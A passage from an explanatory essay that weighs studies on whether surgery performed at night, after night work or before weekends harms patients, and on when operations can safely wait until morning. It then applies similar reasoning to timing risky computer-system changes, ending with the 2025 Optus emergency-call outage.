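*Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan et al., 2015) used Ontario health records to study patients who had one of 12 planned daytime procedures from a physician who had treated other patients between midnight and 07:00. It matched each of them to a patient who had the same procedure from the same physician when the physician had not worked the night before. The study covered 38,978 patients and 1,448 physicians. After night work, 22.2% of patients died, returned to hospital or had a complication, compared with 22.4%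 of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03). Even at the top of that interval, night work would harm about one extra patient in every 200. The result did not vary with the physician's age, the type of procedure or the type of hospital.

American records show a similar result. They cover 498,234 daytime operations at 20 busy hospitals, and in 13,098 of these the surgeon had operated between 23:00 and 07:00 the night before. After adjustment, 5.89% of patients died in hospital or had a major complication when the surgeon had operated overnight, compared with 5.87% when the same surgeon had not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.47 percentage points fewer to 0.51 more, so an increase much larger than one patient in 200 is unlikely here too.

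These results should reassure a patient whose surgeon was called in at 01:00 and who has a planned operation at 10:00. They are much weaker evidence about an operation at 04:00, which takes place during the circadian low and without the full daytime staff.

The records also don't show how long the surgeons slept. The Ontario study counts a surgeon who treated one patient at 00:30 and then slept until 07:00 as having worked overnight, just like one who operated until dawn. *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2009) found no overall effect of night work, but surgical complications were more common when the surgeon had less than six hours available for sleep. A difference that appears only in a subgroup can easily be chance, though tiredness should matter most in this subgroup.

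Exhausted surgeons may also postpone their hardest cases, ask a colleague to do them or let a rested assistant do more of the work, and the records contain only the operations that took place. In the American data, operations after a night's work were about five minutes shorter (112.7 minutes against 117.4). This could be because surgeons had dropped their harder cases, but the researchers adjusted for the type of operation and think the difference is too small to matter. If surgeons do protect patients in this way, a hospital that made it harder to cancel operations could see worse results than either study found.

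### Operating in the middle of the night

A more direct test is to have the same people do the same work by night and by day. In *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, Bereuter, Fries and colleagues (2026) tested 20 surgeons and 55 medical students this way at a hospital in Dresden. Each person did three keyhole surgery tasks in a training box, once at about 01:00 to 02:00 without having slept and once in the morning after a normal night's sleep, with the order of the sessions randomized. The surgeons had typically been awake for 17 hours at the night session.

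At night the surgeons took a median of 192 seconds to move a set of pegs (142 when rested) and 168 seconds to cut out a circle (144 when rested), but they did not make more errors or use a higher peak force. The students, whom the researchers had trained to a set standard, did not slow down in the same way, and they cut the circle faster at night (173 seconds, compared with 196 when rested).

Twenty surgeons are too few to reveal a modest rise in rare errors, and the night session took place just before the circadian low. A training box also can't reproduce bleeding or unexpected anatomy. The slowness does not appear in the Swiss matched pairs either, where operations averaged 92 minutes at night and 97 during the day.

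*Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome* (Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 134 studies of tired surgeons. Surgeons performed worse when tired in 11 of the 24 simulator studies (46%). Of the 110 studies of real operations, 39 (35%) reported worse results when surgeons were tired, 53 no difference, nine better results and nine mixed results. Reijmerink and colleagues suggest that surgeons may put in more effort when operating on a real patient, which would protect the patient but be harder on the surgeon.

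None of the 110 studies of real operations measured tiredness directly, and 86 used the time of day as a proxy. Most of these studies are therefore about night surgery, and they can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of sicker patients and smaller staff. Counting the studies that found harm also gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

Four of the simulator studies found that both thinking and hand skills declined with tiredness, and in three of them thinking declined more. Reijmerink and colleagues argue that a tired surgeon can still tie a good knot because the movement is automatic, but that decisions in a complex case always take effort. Hobbs and colleagues found roughly the reverse among aircraft mechanics. Neither finding is strong enough to justify reserving one kind of task for the night.

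### Fewer people and more handovers

Patient Safety Solutions points out that on-call teams at night are often less experienced and less used to working together. Laboratories and scanning departments may also have fewer staff. Many people on call have already worked a full day, so short staffing and tiredness tend to occur together.

The early evening helps to separate the effects of tiredness and reduced staffing, because many of the day staff have gone home but most people are close to their second peak of alertness. The newsletter cites a Canadian hospital where, after adjustment for age and illness grade, patients who had surgery between 15:30 and 23:29 were 1.43 times as likely to die within 30 days as daytime patients, and those who had surgery between 23:30 and 07:29 were 2.17 times as likely. Some of the rise therefore came well before the circadian low, which suggests that something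 other than the staff's body clocks was involved. However, the analysis adjusted for only two patient characteristics, so other differences between the patients could explain much of the rise, and the much larger Norwegian hip study found almost no extra risk in the evening.

In *Effects of night surgery on postoperative mortality and morbidity*, Althoff, Wachtendorf and colleagues (2021) tried to work out how much of the night effect came through particular features of night care. This is the study from the previous section that counted night as starting at 17:00. The odds of a complication within 30 days were 41% higher at night after adjustment, and the odds of death were 26% higher, or 35% higher for non-emergency operations.

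The anaesthetist handed the patient over to a colleague during 22.6% of night operations and 8.8% of daytime ones, and the odds of a complication were about 10% higher after a handover. Althoff and colleagues estimated that if handovers were as rare at night as by day, the night effect on complications would be 4.1% smaller, a drop of less than two of its 41 percentage points. Blood transfusions, which were also more common at night (5.5% of operations against 2.8%), accounted for about another 5%. Roughly nine-tenths of the night effect therefore came from something else, which could include tiredness, unrecorded illness and the shortage of staff on the wards.

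The effect of handovers is disputed. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies of over a million patients in total. They estimated that, for deaths and complications combined, the risk was 1.44 times as high after a handover (1.23 to 1.69). Results varied widely between the studies, and almost none of that variation was due to chance.

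That pooled figure is probably too high. It combines eight studies, and the review lists adjusted ratios between 0.89 and 1.12 for six of them. A seventh, of only 927 bowel operations, had a ratio of 1.44, and the eighth, from Ontario, had ratios between 1.18 and 1.45 for separate outcomes. These numbers can't average 1.44, so the calculation may have included figures that weren't adjusted for illness or the length of the operation. Those adjustments matter because a long, difficult operation is more likely both to run past a shift change and to go wrong. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, studied 12,111 operations at two American hospitals and found no link between handovers and complications after adjusting for illness and the time of day.

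The only randomised trial among the 14 studies also found no harm. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*, assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals either to have a handover during a major operation or to keep the same anaesthetist throughout. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, against 33% of the other group. The odds ratio was 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10), a range that only just includes the 10% increase that Althoff and colleagues reported. According to a summary of Meersch's talk on the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, the trial excluded night and weekend surgery, so its results don't rule out that handovers do more harm when both anaesthetists are tired.

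Evidence from heart surgery in Ontario makes that less likely. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, patients whose anaesthetist changed during the operation died within a year at 1.65 times the rate of other patients (1.26 to 2.16) if the operation began during regular working hours. The researchers found no such link for operations that began in the evening, at night or at a weekend. A fresh anaesthetist may help more late in the day, when the one leaving is tired, but there may also have been too few out-of-hours handovers to show a difference.

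### Surgery just before a weekend

Hospitals also have fewer doctors and nurses at weekends, so comparing operations on different weekdays is another way to test the effect of staffing. A surgeon operating at 10:00 on a Friday should be about as alert as one operating at 10:00 on a Monday, but the Friday patient spends the first two days of recovery over the weekend.

Ranganathan, Riveros and colleagues (2025), in *Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery*, compared 429,691 Ontario patients who had one of 25 common operations on the last working day before a weekend or the first working day after it. Within 30 days, 8.49% of the pre-weekend patients had died, returned to hospital or had a complication, against 8.13% of the post-weekend patients (odds ratio 1.05, 1.02 to 1.08). This is about one extra patient in 280. Deaths were rare in both groups, at 0.16% and 0.15%.

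Staffing may not be the whole explanation even here. The surgeons who operated before the weekend had a median of 14 years in practice, against 17 for those who operated after it, and the gap in outcomes narrowed when the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians. Friday's staff may also have lost more sleep over the working week than Monday's. But surgeons who expect fewer staff at the weekend may schedule easier patients on Fridays, which would make the real effect of the weekend larger than the measured one.

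Emergency patients seemed to be an exception, since they did slightly better before the weekend (0.96, 0.94 to 0.99). Ranganathan and colleagues attributed this to patients in the Monday group who had waited over the weekend for their operation. When they excluded those patients, the pre-weekend group again did worse.

Estimates of the weekend effect vary across other studies. Ranganathan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than eight million patients in which the odds of death after planned surgery were 24% higher on a Friday than on a Monday. They also cite an earlier Ontario study that found no difference in deaths. That study covered only planned operations in normal hours, with a hospital stay of at least two days. A small staffing effect seems likely, but probably well below 24%.

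### The patient's own body clock

Surgery might also go worse at some hours because of the patient's body clock, which affects inflammation and perhaps the heart's ability to survive a period without blood. Heart surgery is the best place to look for this because the surgeon usually stops the heart for an hour or so. Montaigne and colleagues reported in 2018 that patients who had an aortic valve replaced in the afternoon had fewer major heart problems afterwards than those who had it replaced in the morning. They traced the difference to REV-ERBα, a protein in the body clock. If they were right, patients would do better in the afternoon regardless of how alert their surgeon was.

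Later studies have mostly not found the effect. Kitchen and colleagues cite several studies and a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference between morning and afternoon. Cochrane's *Does the time of day when heart surgery is performed influence patient outcomes?* (2026) found only one randomised trial, with 88 participants. Blood tests suggested less damage to the heart muscle after afternoon surgery, but nobody in either group died in hospital, and there was no clear difference in heart attacks. No trial has measured survival after patients went home.

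The British heart surgery data from Kitchen and colleagues fit Montaigne's theory poorly. After adjustment, patients whose operations began between 10:00 and 11:59 died of cardiovascular disease at 1.18 times the rate (1.00 to 1.39) of those whose operations began between 07:00 and 09:59. Patients who started in the late afternoon, who should have done best under that theory, died at 1.12 times the rate of the early group (0.98 to 1.28). Deaths from all causes did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

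Late morning starts are also unusual, accounting for only 1,966 of the 24,068 patients. British heart surgeons normally do one operation in the morning and one in the afternoon, so a 10:30 start often means a delay. The higher predicted risk of these patients suggests they were sicker to begin with, and more of them had already had a heart operation. Kitchen and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk, but the cause of a delay may be a sign of trouble that the prediction misses. The interval starts at 1.00 and is one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence for any effect of the hour.

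Hospitals can learn little from this about night surgery, because Kitchen and colleagues excluded operations that began before 07:00 or after 19:59. Night surgery would be hard to study, because most patients and surgeons sleep at night, so their body clocks reach their low points together.

### Rested staff or a full hospital

At 09:00 on a weekday, most hospitals have both rested teams and a full staff, so comparing day with night can't show which matters more. Scheduling operations for when the team is rested differs from scheduling them for when the hospital is fully staffed only when one is true without the other.

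If a surgeon has operated for part of the night and has planned operations the next morning, a rule about rest would cancel them, while a rule about staffing would let them go ahead. The two large studies of surgeons after night work support going ahead in the average case, provided surgeons can still cancel. The evidence is less reassuring for surgeons who had less than six hours to sleep.

A rule about rest would let a well-rested surgeon operate on a Friday afternoon, while a rule about staffing would favour having the same surgeon operate on Monday. For planned surgery, the Ontario data mildly support Monday, with a gain of about one patient in 280. Other considerations, such as a patient's pain or a theatre that would otherwise stand empty, could outweigh a gain that small.

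Hospitals could also staff nights with a separate team that has slept during the day. None of these studies compared such a team with ordinary on-call staff. The closest evidence is on transplant surgeons, whose results in some series were no worse at night. Linzey and colleagues, whom Patient Safety Solutions cites, suggest that this is because transplant teams know each other well, often work at night and do one kind of operation. Transplant surgeons get tired too, so their results may depend more on how the teams are organised than on sleep, but nobody has tested this explanation.

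When a gallbladder patient arrives in the evening, moving the operation from 02:00 to 09:00 guarantees a better-staffed hospital, but it provides a rested surgeon only if someone other than the on-call surgeon operates. Staffing is therefore a somewhat stronger reason than tiredness to wait until morning, though its measured effects are also small. Tiredness could account for anywhere from none to most of the 16% excess in the odds of death. No study has compared rested and tired teams doing the same operation at 04:00, so the best evidence that tiredness contributes is still the laboratory research on alertness.

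## Deciding which operations can wait until morning

A surgeon who postpones an operation until morning avoids any extra risk of night surgery, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. Waiting also has smaller costs, such as another night of pain, or a planned operation that somebody else loses the next day. Waiting is the better choice when

(night risk − day risk) × size of the harm > cost of delay

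The night risk is the chance of a bad outcome if the operation goes ahead tonight. The day risk is the chance of the same outcome at the hour when it would otherwise take place, which may be well after 09:00. The cost of delay is the expected harm from waiting, in the same units as the left side of the rule. If both sides count deaths, the rule only compares two probabilities. If the left side counts infections and the right side counts nights in hospital, somebody has to decide how many nights in hospital are as bad as one infection.

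In the Stockholm study of blood on the brain's surface, the odds ratio of 1.58 meant about 2.0 percentage points more complications at night, or one extra complication for every 51 patients. If waiting only adds one night in hospital per patient, it is worthwhile when a complication is worse than 51 extra nights in hospital. Many patients would probably consider a pocket of pus beneath the brain's covering worse than that. But the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points, which puts the threshold at about 725 nights at the low end and 22 at the high end.

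Now suppose that the delay itself also causes an equally serious complication in one patient in every hundred. Waiting is still better if operating at night adds 2.0 or 4.5 percentage points of risk, but worse if it adds 0.1. The two choices are equal at an odds ratio of about 1.29. Based on the Stockholm data alone, the chance that the true ratio is above 1.29 is roughly five in six. However, two other studies of the same operation found no added harm at night, and a ratio of 1.16, the pooled figure for deaths across all surgery, would add only 0.6 points, which favors operating tonight. To decide, the hospital only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 1.29.

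These figures are also averages. A drowsy patient with blood pushing the brain far to one side has much more to lose by waiting than an alert patient with a headache.

### How British hospitals sort emergencies

At 22:00 a surgeon seldom has these numbers for the patient. British hospitals instead assign each patient an urgency class, which sets a deadline, and staff then look for a good time to operate before then. The system comes from the National Confidential Enquiry into Perioperative Deaths (NCEPOD), which the surgical Royal Colleges set up to investigate deaths after operations.

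NCEPOD's 1997 report, *Who Operates When?*, surveyed 355 hospitals over seven days. Laurance (1997) reported in The Independent that surgeons did about 3,500 weekday operations between 18:00 and 08:00, 428 of them after midnight. Staff had labelled more than nine in ten of the out-of-hours operations as emergencies, but the report concluded that very few were too urgent to wait. In another study of several hospitals, a panel of surgeons judged that about a third of the emergency operations done at night could safely have waited until the next day. Panels judge cases afterwards, when they may know how the patient fared, so a third is probably nearer the upper limit of the share that surgeons could have recognised as safe to delay at the time.

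NCEPOD repeated the survey for a second report in 2003, covering about 72,000 cases. *Who Operates When? II* (Martin, 2004), an editorial by NCEPOD's coordinator for surgery, compares the two surveys. Junior surgeons did 65% of emergency operations at night in the first survey and 20% in the second. Junior anaesthetists' share fell from 68% to 45%. Training grades changed in between, so the comparison is rough. Over the same period, the share of hospitals with scheduled daytime sessions for emergencies rose from 51% to 63%. Martin argues that the few operations that can't wait, such as repairing a burst aorta, tend to be the hardest, so fully trained surgeons and anaesthetists should do them. Moving the easier cases to the daytime therefore leaves the night team with mostly difficult operations.

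Staff had not been using the old urgency labels consistently. Three eight-year-olds with similar forearm fractures had gone down as "emergency", "urgent" and "scheduled". NCEPOD replaced the labels in December 2004 with four classes. One operation can fall into any of them, as the removal of part of the large bowel illustrates:

| Class | Time to theatre | Where and when | Reason for removing part of the bowel |
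|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Within minutes of the decision to operate | Next available theatre, interrupting other lists if necessary | Life-threatening bleeding |
| Urgent | Within hours | Daytime emergency list, or an out-of-hours theatre, including at night | Perforated bowel |
| Expedited | Within days | Spare space on a planned list, or a daytime emergency list, but not at night | A blockage that is developing |
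| Elective | Planned in advance | Planned list | Cancer that is not blocking the bowel |

The consultant who will operate should choose the class when deciding to operate. NCEPOD warns staff not to change a patient's class to match the list the patient ends up on. If staff relabel an urgent patient as elective because the operation was on an elective list, managers cannot check whether urgent patients are waiting too long or whether surgeons are doing expedited work at 02:00.

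A stable patient with an inflamed gallbladder and no sepsis fits the expedited class, so the operation would go on the morning list. If the patient develops sepsis overnight, the class changes to urgent and the surgeon may have to operate at once.

The waiting rule matters most for the urgent class, because "within hours" can mean either tonight or tomorrow. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' audit of emergency abdominal surgery splits this class into patients who need theatre within 2 to 6 hours and those who need it within 6 to 18. If the surgeon decides at 22:00, the more urgent group must reach theatre by 04:00 and the less urgent group by 16:00 the next day, so only the less urgent group can wait for a 09:00 start. Half of that group reached theatre within 6.2 hours, and about 76% arrived within their 18-hour limit.

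### Broken hips

Delaying surgery for a broken hip seems to do little harm for the first several hours and more after that. Until the operation, the patient is in pain, loses blood and can't get out of bed, which makes chest infections, blood clots and confusion more likely.

In *Accelerated surgery versus standard care in hip fracture (HIP ATTACK)*, the HIP ATTACK Investigators (2020) randomly assigned 2,970 patients at 69 hospitals in 17 countries to surgery as fast as possible, with a goal of six hours from diagnosis, or to their hospital's usual timetable. The fast group waited a median of 6 hours and the others 24. Within 90 days, 9% of the fast group and 10% of the others had died (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.72 to 1.14), and 22% of each group had died or had another major complication. But fewer patients in the fast group became delirious (9% against 12%) or had a urinary infection (8% against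 10%), and the fast group got out of bed 21 hours sooner.

The HIP ATTACK trial included only patients whose doctors diagnosed the fracture during regular working hours. Staff moved patients assigned to faster surgery ahead of planned operations and sometimes added an extra slot at the end of the day. The trial therefore compared same-day surgery with next-day surgery, not surgery at 02:00 with surgery at 09:00. A patient who arrives at 22:00 can't have both an early operation and a rested team. For them, the trial suggests only that operating early is unlikely to make a large difference to survival.

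Some patients may be exceptions. After the trial, the investigators looked separately at the 12% of patients who already had raised blood levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. In this group, 10% died after fast surgery and 24% after the usual wait. Among the other patients, 9.4% died after fast surgery and 8.6% after the usual wait. The benefit in the troponin group could easily be chance, because the investigators had not planned this comparison and made several others like it. If it is real, a blood test on arrival would identify the patients who should not wait until morning.

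A meta-analysis of three trials, *Accelerated Care of Patients with Hip Fractures*, also found no clear difference in deaths between faster and usual surgery (risk ratio 0.94, 0.78 to 1.14). Randomised trials have not tested waits of two days or more, which would be hard to justify, so the evidence on long waits comes from hospital records. *Association Between Wait Time and 30-Day Mortality*, a Canadian study, matched 13,731 patients who waited more than 24 hours with as many similar patients who had surgery sooner. Within 30 days, 6.5% of those who waited had died, against 5.8% of the others, or one extra death for every 127 patients who waited.

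Doctors often delay surgery for the sickest patients to treat other problems first, which could make waiting look more dangerous than it is. Warren, Bretherton and Parker (2024), in *Delay to surgery beyond 12 hours*, tried to avoid this problem by excluding patients delayed for medical reasons. They still found higher mortality after 12 hours among more than 10,000 patients at one English hospital. The harm may also fall mainly on frail people. Greve, Ek and colleagues (2023), in *Waiting more than 24 hours for hip fracture surgery*, used Swedish register data and linked waits of over 24 hours to worse outcomes in sicker patients. Another Swedish study, *No association between waiting time to surgery and mortality for healthier patients*, found no such link in healthier ones.

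The evidence is least consistent for waits of less than a day. In *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours* (Pankratz, Wolters and colleagues, 2026), all 1,051 patients at a German hospital had surgery within 24 hours. After a year, 30.9% of those who waited less than 6 hours had died, compared with 26.4% of those who waited 6 to 12 hours and 31.5% of those who waited longer. These differences could be due to chance. *The Preoperative Waiting Time on Long-Term Survival Following Elderly Hip Fracture Surgery* (a 2025 registry study) estimated that 90-day mortality began to rise after about 15.5 hours. For patients on blood-thinning drugs, however, the risk was lowest at about 22 hours and higher with earlier or later surgery. Some of these patients presumably benefit from waiting while the drug wears off.

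In *Arthroplasty for femoral neck fracture of the elderly*, Beckers, Lerchenberger and colleagues (2026) advise surgery within 24 to 36 hours of admission. They accept operating after hours if an experienced team is available, and otherwise consider it reasonable to wait for the daytime. A patient admitted at 18:00 who has surgery at 09:00 the next morning has waited 15 hours, but missing that morning's list and having surgery a day later would extend the wait to 39 hours, past the 36-hour limit.

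### Appendicitis

Surgeons used to remove an inflamed appendix as soon as they could, for fear that it would perforate, or burst, and spill its contents into the abdomen. Jalava, Sallinen and colleagues tested whether a longer wait in hospital makes this more likely in *Role of preoperative in-hospital delay on appendiceal perforation while awaiting appendicectomy (PERFECT)* (2023). They randomly assigned adults with no sign of complicated appendicitis to surgery within 8 hours or within 24. According to BJS Academy's 2024 summary of the 1,822-patient trial, the appendix had perforated in 8% of those scheduled for surgery within 8 hours and 9% of those scheduled within 24. Complication rates were also similar.

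The researchers had decided in advance to accept the longer wait if it added fewer than five percentage points to the perforation rate. In JournalFeed's *The PERFECT RCT*, its editor, Clay Smith, objects that this margin is generous. The trial's confidence interval includes up to 3.2 points more perforation in the group that waited, and Smith concludes that surgeons should still operate as soon as possible. But that conclusion only follows if operating sooner adds no risk of its own. For a patient diagnosed at 22:00, operating sooner means night surgery, so the possible 3.2-point increase has to be weighed against any risk that operating at night adds.

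*Journal Review in Emergency General Surgery Appendicitis*, notes from the surgical podcast Behind the Knife, describes another randomised trial, which compared appendix removal between 20:00 and 04:00 with delayed surgery. Complications within 30 days were 12 percentage points less common in the delayed group. That gap is far bigger than the observational studies would suggest, since their pooled odds ratio for complications after removing an appendix at night was 0.93. The researchers also had to stop recruiting early, and small trials can give very inaccurate estimates. The result is good evidence that a short wait does no harm, but weaker evidence that it prevents one complication in every eight patients.

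Both trials are less helpful when a scan or blood test suggests that the appendix has already burst. Anthuber, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of in-hospital delay of appendectomy in complicated appendicitis*, studied 1,027 such patients at a hospital in Augsburg. They matched 327 who waited more than six hours after diagnosis with 327 similar patients who had surgery sooner. Perforation rates were 47.1% for those who waited and 46.5% for those who had surgery sooner, and complication rates were 21.4% and 23.5%.

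That result doesn't rule out harm from the longer wait. The odds ratio for perforation has an interval from 0.75 to 1.41, so waiting longer could have raised the perforation rate by as many as nine percentage points. Surgeons also took patients to theatre sooner if their abdominal muscles tensed when touched, a sign of serious inflammation. Matching corrects for that sign, but not for a surgeon's unrecorded impression that someone looked ill. And 88% of the patients had surgery within 12 hours, so the study can't support leaving patients like these until the following afternoon.

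Time since the pain began seems to matter more than time in hospital. In *The impact of timing on outcomes in appendicectomy*, perforation rates were 25.3% when surgery took place within 24 hours of the first symptoms, 29.9% at 24 to 48 hours and 40.6% after 48 hours. In Augsburg too, symptoms lasting more than 48 hours before admission raised the odds of perforation by 45%. A surgeon deciding at 22:00 whether to wait until morning should therefore ask when the pain started as well as when the patient arrived.

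Children need separate evidence, because PERFECT included only adults. *Impact of preoperative delay on perforation in pediatric appendicitis* notes that good studies of delay in children are scarce.

### Procedures that staff keep to working hours

British authorities have decided in advance that a few procedures should normally wait for working hours. The cancer drug vincristine is meant to go into a vein. If someone injects it by mistake into the fluid around the spinal cord, as has happened when a patient was due to have a different drug there, the patient almost always dies, and no antidote exists. Department of Health guidance therefore limits spinal chemotherapy to normal working hours, except in exceptional circumstances, and to staff on an approved register. Because a patient rarely loses anything by having the spinal injection at 10:00 the next morning instead of 22:00, even a tiny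 extra risk of a fatal error at night is enough to justify the rule.

British guidelines on blood transfusion similarly advise staff to avoid giving blood overnight unless the patient clinically needs it. Staff cannot take the blood back once they have given it, and a dangerous reaction can start within minutes. The early signs are harder to notice when the patient is asleep and few nurses are on the ward. A patient who is bleeding heavily still gets blood at 03:00, because waiting would be more dangerous.

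Neither rule requires calculation at the bedside, and staff who might be tired don't have to judge whether they are too tired. The rules would be much harder to justify for hip fractures, where the harm from delay varies from patient to patient.

### Making the wait safer

Hospitals can also reduce the harm from delay. Antibiotics do this to a limited extent for appendicitis. *Early Preoperative Antibiotics Before Appendectomy* (Scott, 2025) reviews a trial by the PERFECT researchers in which some patients had antibiotics while they waited for surgery. Just as many appendices perforated, but wound infections fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, one fewer for every 63 patients treated. Scott describes the effect as only marginally significant.

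Transplants have been among the hardest operations to move to the daytime, because donors die at unpredictable hours and an organ starts to deteriorate once it loses its blood supply. Surgeons have traditionally packed donor lungs in ice and aimed to transplant them within about six to eight hours, which often means operating at night. Researchers in Toronto found that lungs keep longer at about 10°C than on ice, and transplant teams have since stored lungs overnight at that temperature and begun surgery in the morning. In a small trial in Groningen, in the Netherlands, surgeons kept livers overnight on a machine that pumped cold, oxygen-rich fluid through them, then transplanted them during the day.

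These methods change the right-hand side of the waiting rule. They are not evidence that daytime transplants are safer, since in some series the results at night were already no worse. A hospital may still want them because a planned start lets it arrange staff and an intensive care bed.

### When waiting goes wrong

The waiting rule assumes that a postponed operation will actually take place in the morning. In the 1997 survey, a surgeon described a patient with a hand injury who waited 30 hours for a free theatre and still had surgery at 01:00. The randomised trial of delayed appendix removal ended early because the hospital could no longer reliably offer daytime slots for emergencies.

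Hip fracture audits suggest that delays to surgery are common. The National Hip Fracture Database's *KPI overview* reports that 57% of patients had prompt surgery in the year to February 2026, based on 70,584 cases. The database's 2025 annual report, as quoted by Healthcare Conferences UK, found that 58% had surgery by the day after they arrived, down from 68% in 2019. Some patients waited because they were not fit for surgery. But ANZHFR's *Hip Fracture Registry 2024 Clinical Standard Report*, which covers Australia and New Zealand, lists lack of a theatre as the largest cause of delay, at 45%, and gives an average wait of 38 hours.

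A hospital can build this into the cost of delay. If s is the chance that a patient misses the morning list and waits another day, then

cost of delay = (1 − s) × cost of waiting one night + s × cost of waiting a further day

For a broken hip, we can assume, as in the Canadian records, that waiting the first night causes roughly no extra deaths and waiting past 24 hours causes 0.8 per hundred patients. If two patients in five miss the morning list, waiting leads to about three extra deaths per thousand, so it saves lives overall only if the odds ratio for death at night is above about 1.06. The Norwegian hip data gave 0.91, probably because the night patients were healthier, and the figure for all surgery was 1.16, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. If only one patient in twenty misses the list, waiting is better even if night surgery is barely more dangerous. Whether a hospital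 should postpone hip operations could therefore depend on how busy it is that month.

Patients can also get worse unnoticed while they wait. Postponing an operation until 09:00 lets the surgeon sleep, but a nurse still has to spot a rising pulse or a rigid abdomen at 04:00, during the circadian low. A short-staffed ward may watch a waiting patient less closely than a theatre team would have, which adds to the risk of delay.

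Postponing an operation can turn into neglect through a series of reasonable decisions. Each morning, more urgent patients arrive, so the stable patient who has already waited a night safely goes to the back of the list again. Surgeons who prefer prompt operations argue that hospitals underestimate these further delays. To prevent them, whoever postpones the operation can write down the latest acceptable start time, the signs that would justify operating sooner, and the name of the person who will check for those signs overnight. When the latest start time is close, the patient should go ahead of new arrivals in the same urgency class or have surgery that night.

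## Choosing the hour for a risky change to a computer system

Hospitals tend to move surgery out of the night when a patient can safely wait. Companies often do the opposite with changes to their computer systems, scheduling them for 02:00, when the engineers are least alert. Unlike a surgeon's mistake, which harms one patient, an engineer's mistake affects everyone using the system at the time, and most systems have far fewer users at night.

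### Why maintenance windows fall at night

Some work cannot be done while a system is running. O'Reilly's *Maintenance Windows*, a chapter from a textbook for system administrators, gives the examples of draining and cleaning a data centre's cooling system and moving large volumes of data between file servers. Companies schedule these jobs, along with other major and risky changes, for when an interruption will affect the fewest customers.

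Work that has to stop the system is certain to interrupt the service, and the engineers know roughly how long the interruption will last. Suppose an online shop has 100,000 users an hour by day and 10,000 an hour at night. If one person unable to use the shop for one hour counts as one lost user-hour, a two-hour shutdown causes 200,000 lost user-hours by day and 20,000 at night. Tired engineers would have to do very badly to cancel out a tenfold difference, so night is usually the right time for this work.

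Most changes don't require a shutdown. Engineers can often install a new version of a program on some servers while the others keep running, and users notice nothing unless the new version is faulty. If it is, the harm depends on how long the fault lasts as well as how many people it affects, which weakens the argument for working at night.

The quiet hours may also be busy for the most important customers. AWS Community, a site for users of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, describes a startup whose developers, after several failed releases, began staying late to release new versions after business hours, when they expected few people to be using the product. They later found that some customers relied on it for critical work during those hours, and they had to move the releases again.

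### What the night takes away

An engineer who starts work at 02:00 is entering the circadian low and has usually been awake since the previous morning. Fewer people are also available to help. If the change affects a program that a colleague wrote, the engineer has to wake that colleague, who will be slow at first because of sleep inertia.

There is also less traffic at night to reveal a fault. Brooker, an AWS engineer giving a personal view, explains in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that software problems tend to appear when a system is doing work, so releasing a new version that nobody uses and then waiting reveals very little. Testing usually catches the simple faults, and the remaining ones often depend on real customers' data and behaviour.

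For example, suppose a change to the shop's database makes every order take a tenth of a second, and the database handles one order at a time. It can then process 36,000 orders an hour. If each user places one order, that is enough for the 10,000 users an hour at night, and the engineer who checks the system at 02:30 will find nothing wrong. At 09:00, when 100,000 users an hour arrive, the database will fall behind within minutes.

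### Counting the harm in user-hours

A simple model puts these considerations together:

expected harm = chance of a fault × users per hour × hours until someone has found and fixed it

Suppose the shop's engineers make a change by day that goes wrong, and they find and fix the fault in half an hour. With 100,000 users an hour, the fault disrupts 50,000 user-hours. At night, with 10,000 users an hour, the same fault would have to last five hours to do as much harm. If an alarm wakes someone who fixes it within an hour, it disrupts at most 10,000 user-hours, a fifth of the daytime figure.

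But if nobody notices the fault, the harm grows quickly in the morning. A fault that begins at 02:00 has caused 50,000 lost user-hours by 07:00. If 50,000 people an hour use the shop from 07:00 to 09:00, that adds another 100,000. If complaints reach the engineers at 09:00 and the repair takes half an hour at full daytime traffic, the total is 200,000 user-hours, four times the harm of the daytime fault.

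Tiredness also makes faults more likely, but for this shop a modest rise in the error rate matters much less than the time it takes to notice and repair a fault. If faults were 25% more likely at night, the break-even point would fall from five hours to four. Even if they were twice as likely, night would still be better as long as someone fixed the fault within two and a half hours.

Some faults are detected only after they have affected a certain number of people, and in those cases making the change at night protects fewer people than the traffic figures suggest. If an alarm goes off after 1,000 failed orders, 1,000 customers lose their orders whether that takes 36 seconds by day or six minutes at night. Working at night then reduces the harm only during the repair, when fewer customers are arriving but a sleepy engineer may need longer.

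The model gives all users equal weight and assumes that the harm stops when the system is working again. It therefore suits an online shop whose pages fail to load. It is a poor guide for services on which someone's life may depend, and for changes that damage stored data, because wrong addresses in the order database stay wrong after the site recovers.

### Optus, September 2025

At about 00:30 on 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers contracted by the Australian telecommunications company Optus began upgrading the software on one of its firewalls, which filter network traffic. For almost 14 hours, most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed for Optus customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. In a situation report six days later, Australia's Department of Infrastructure counted 631 affected calls, 480 of which never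 got through. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, although South Australian police later said it was unlikely to have caused one of them, that of an eight-week-old boy.

Optus had planned the upgrade weeks in advance and rated it low risk. It was the 16th of 18 firewall upgrades, and the first 15 had gone well. This time the engineer did not reroute traffic away from the firewall before taking it out of service for the upgrade. The network rerouted ordinary calls automatically, but not emergency calls.

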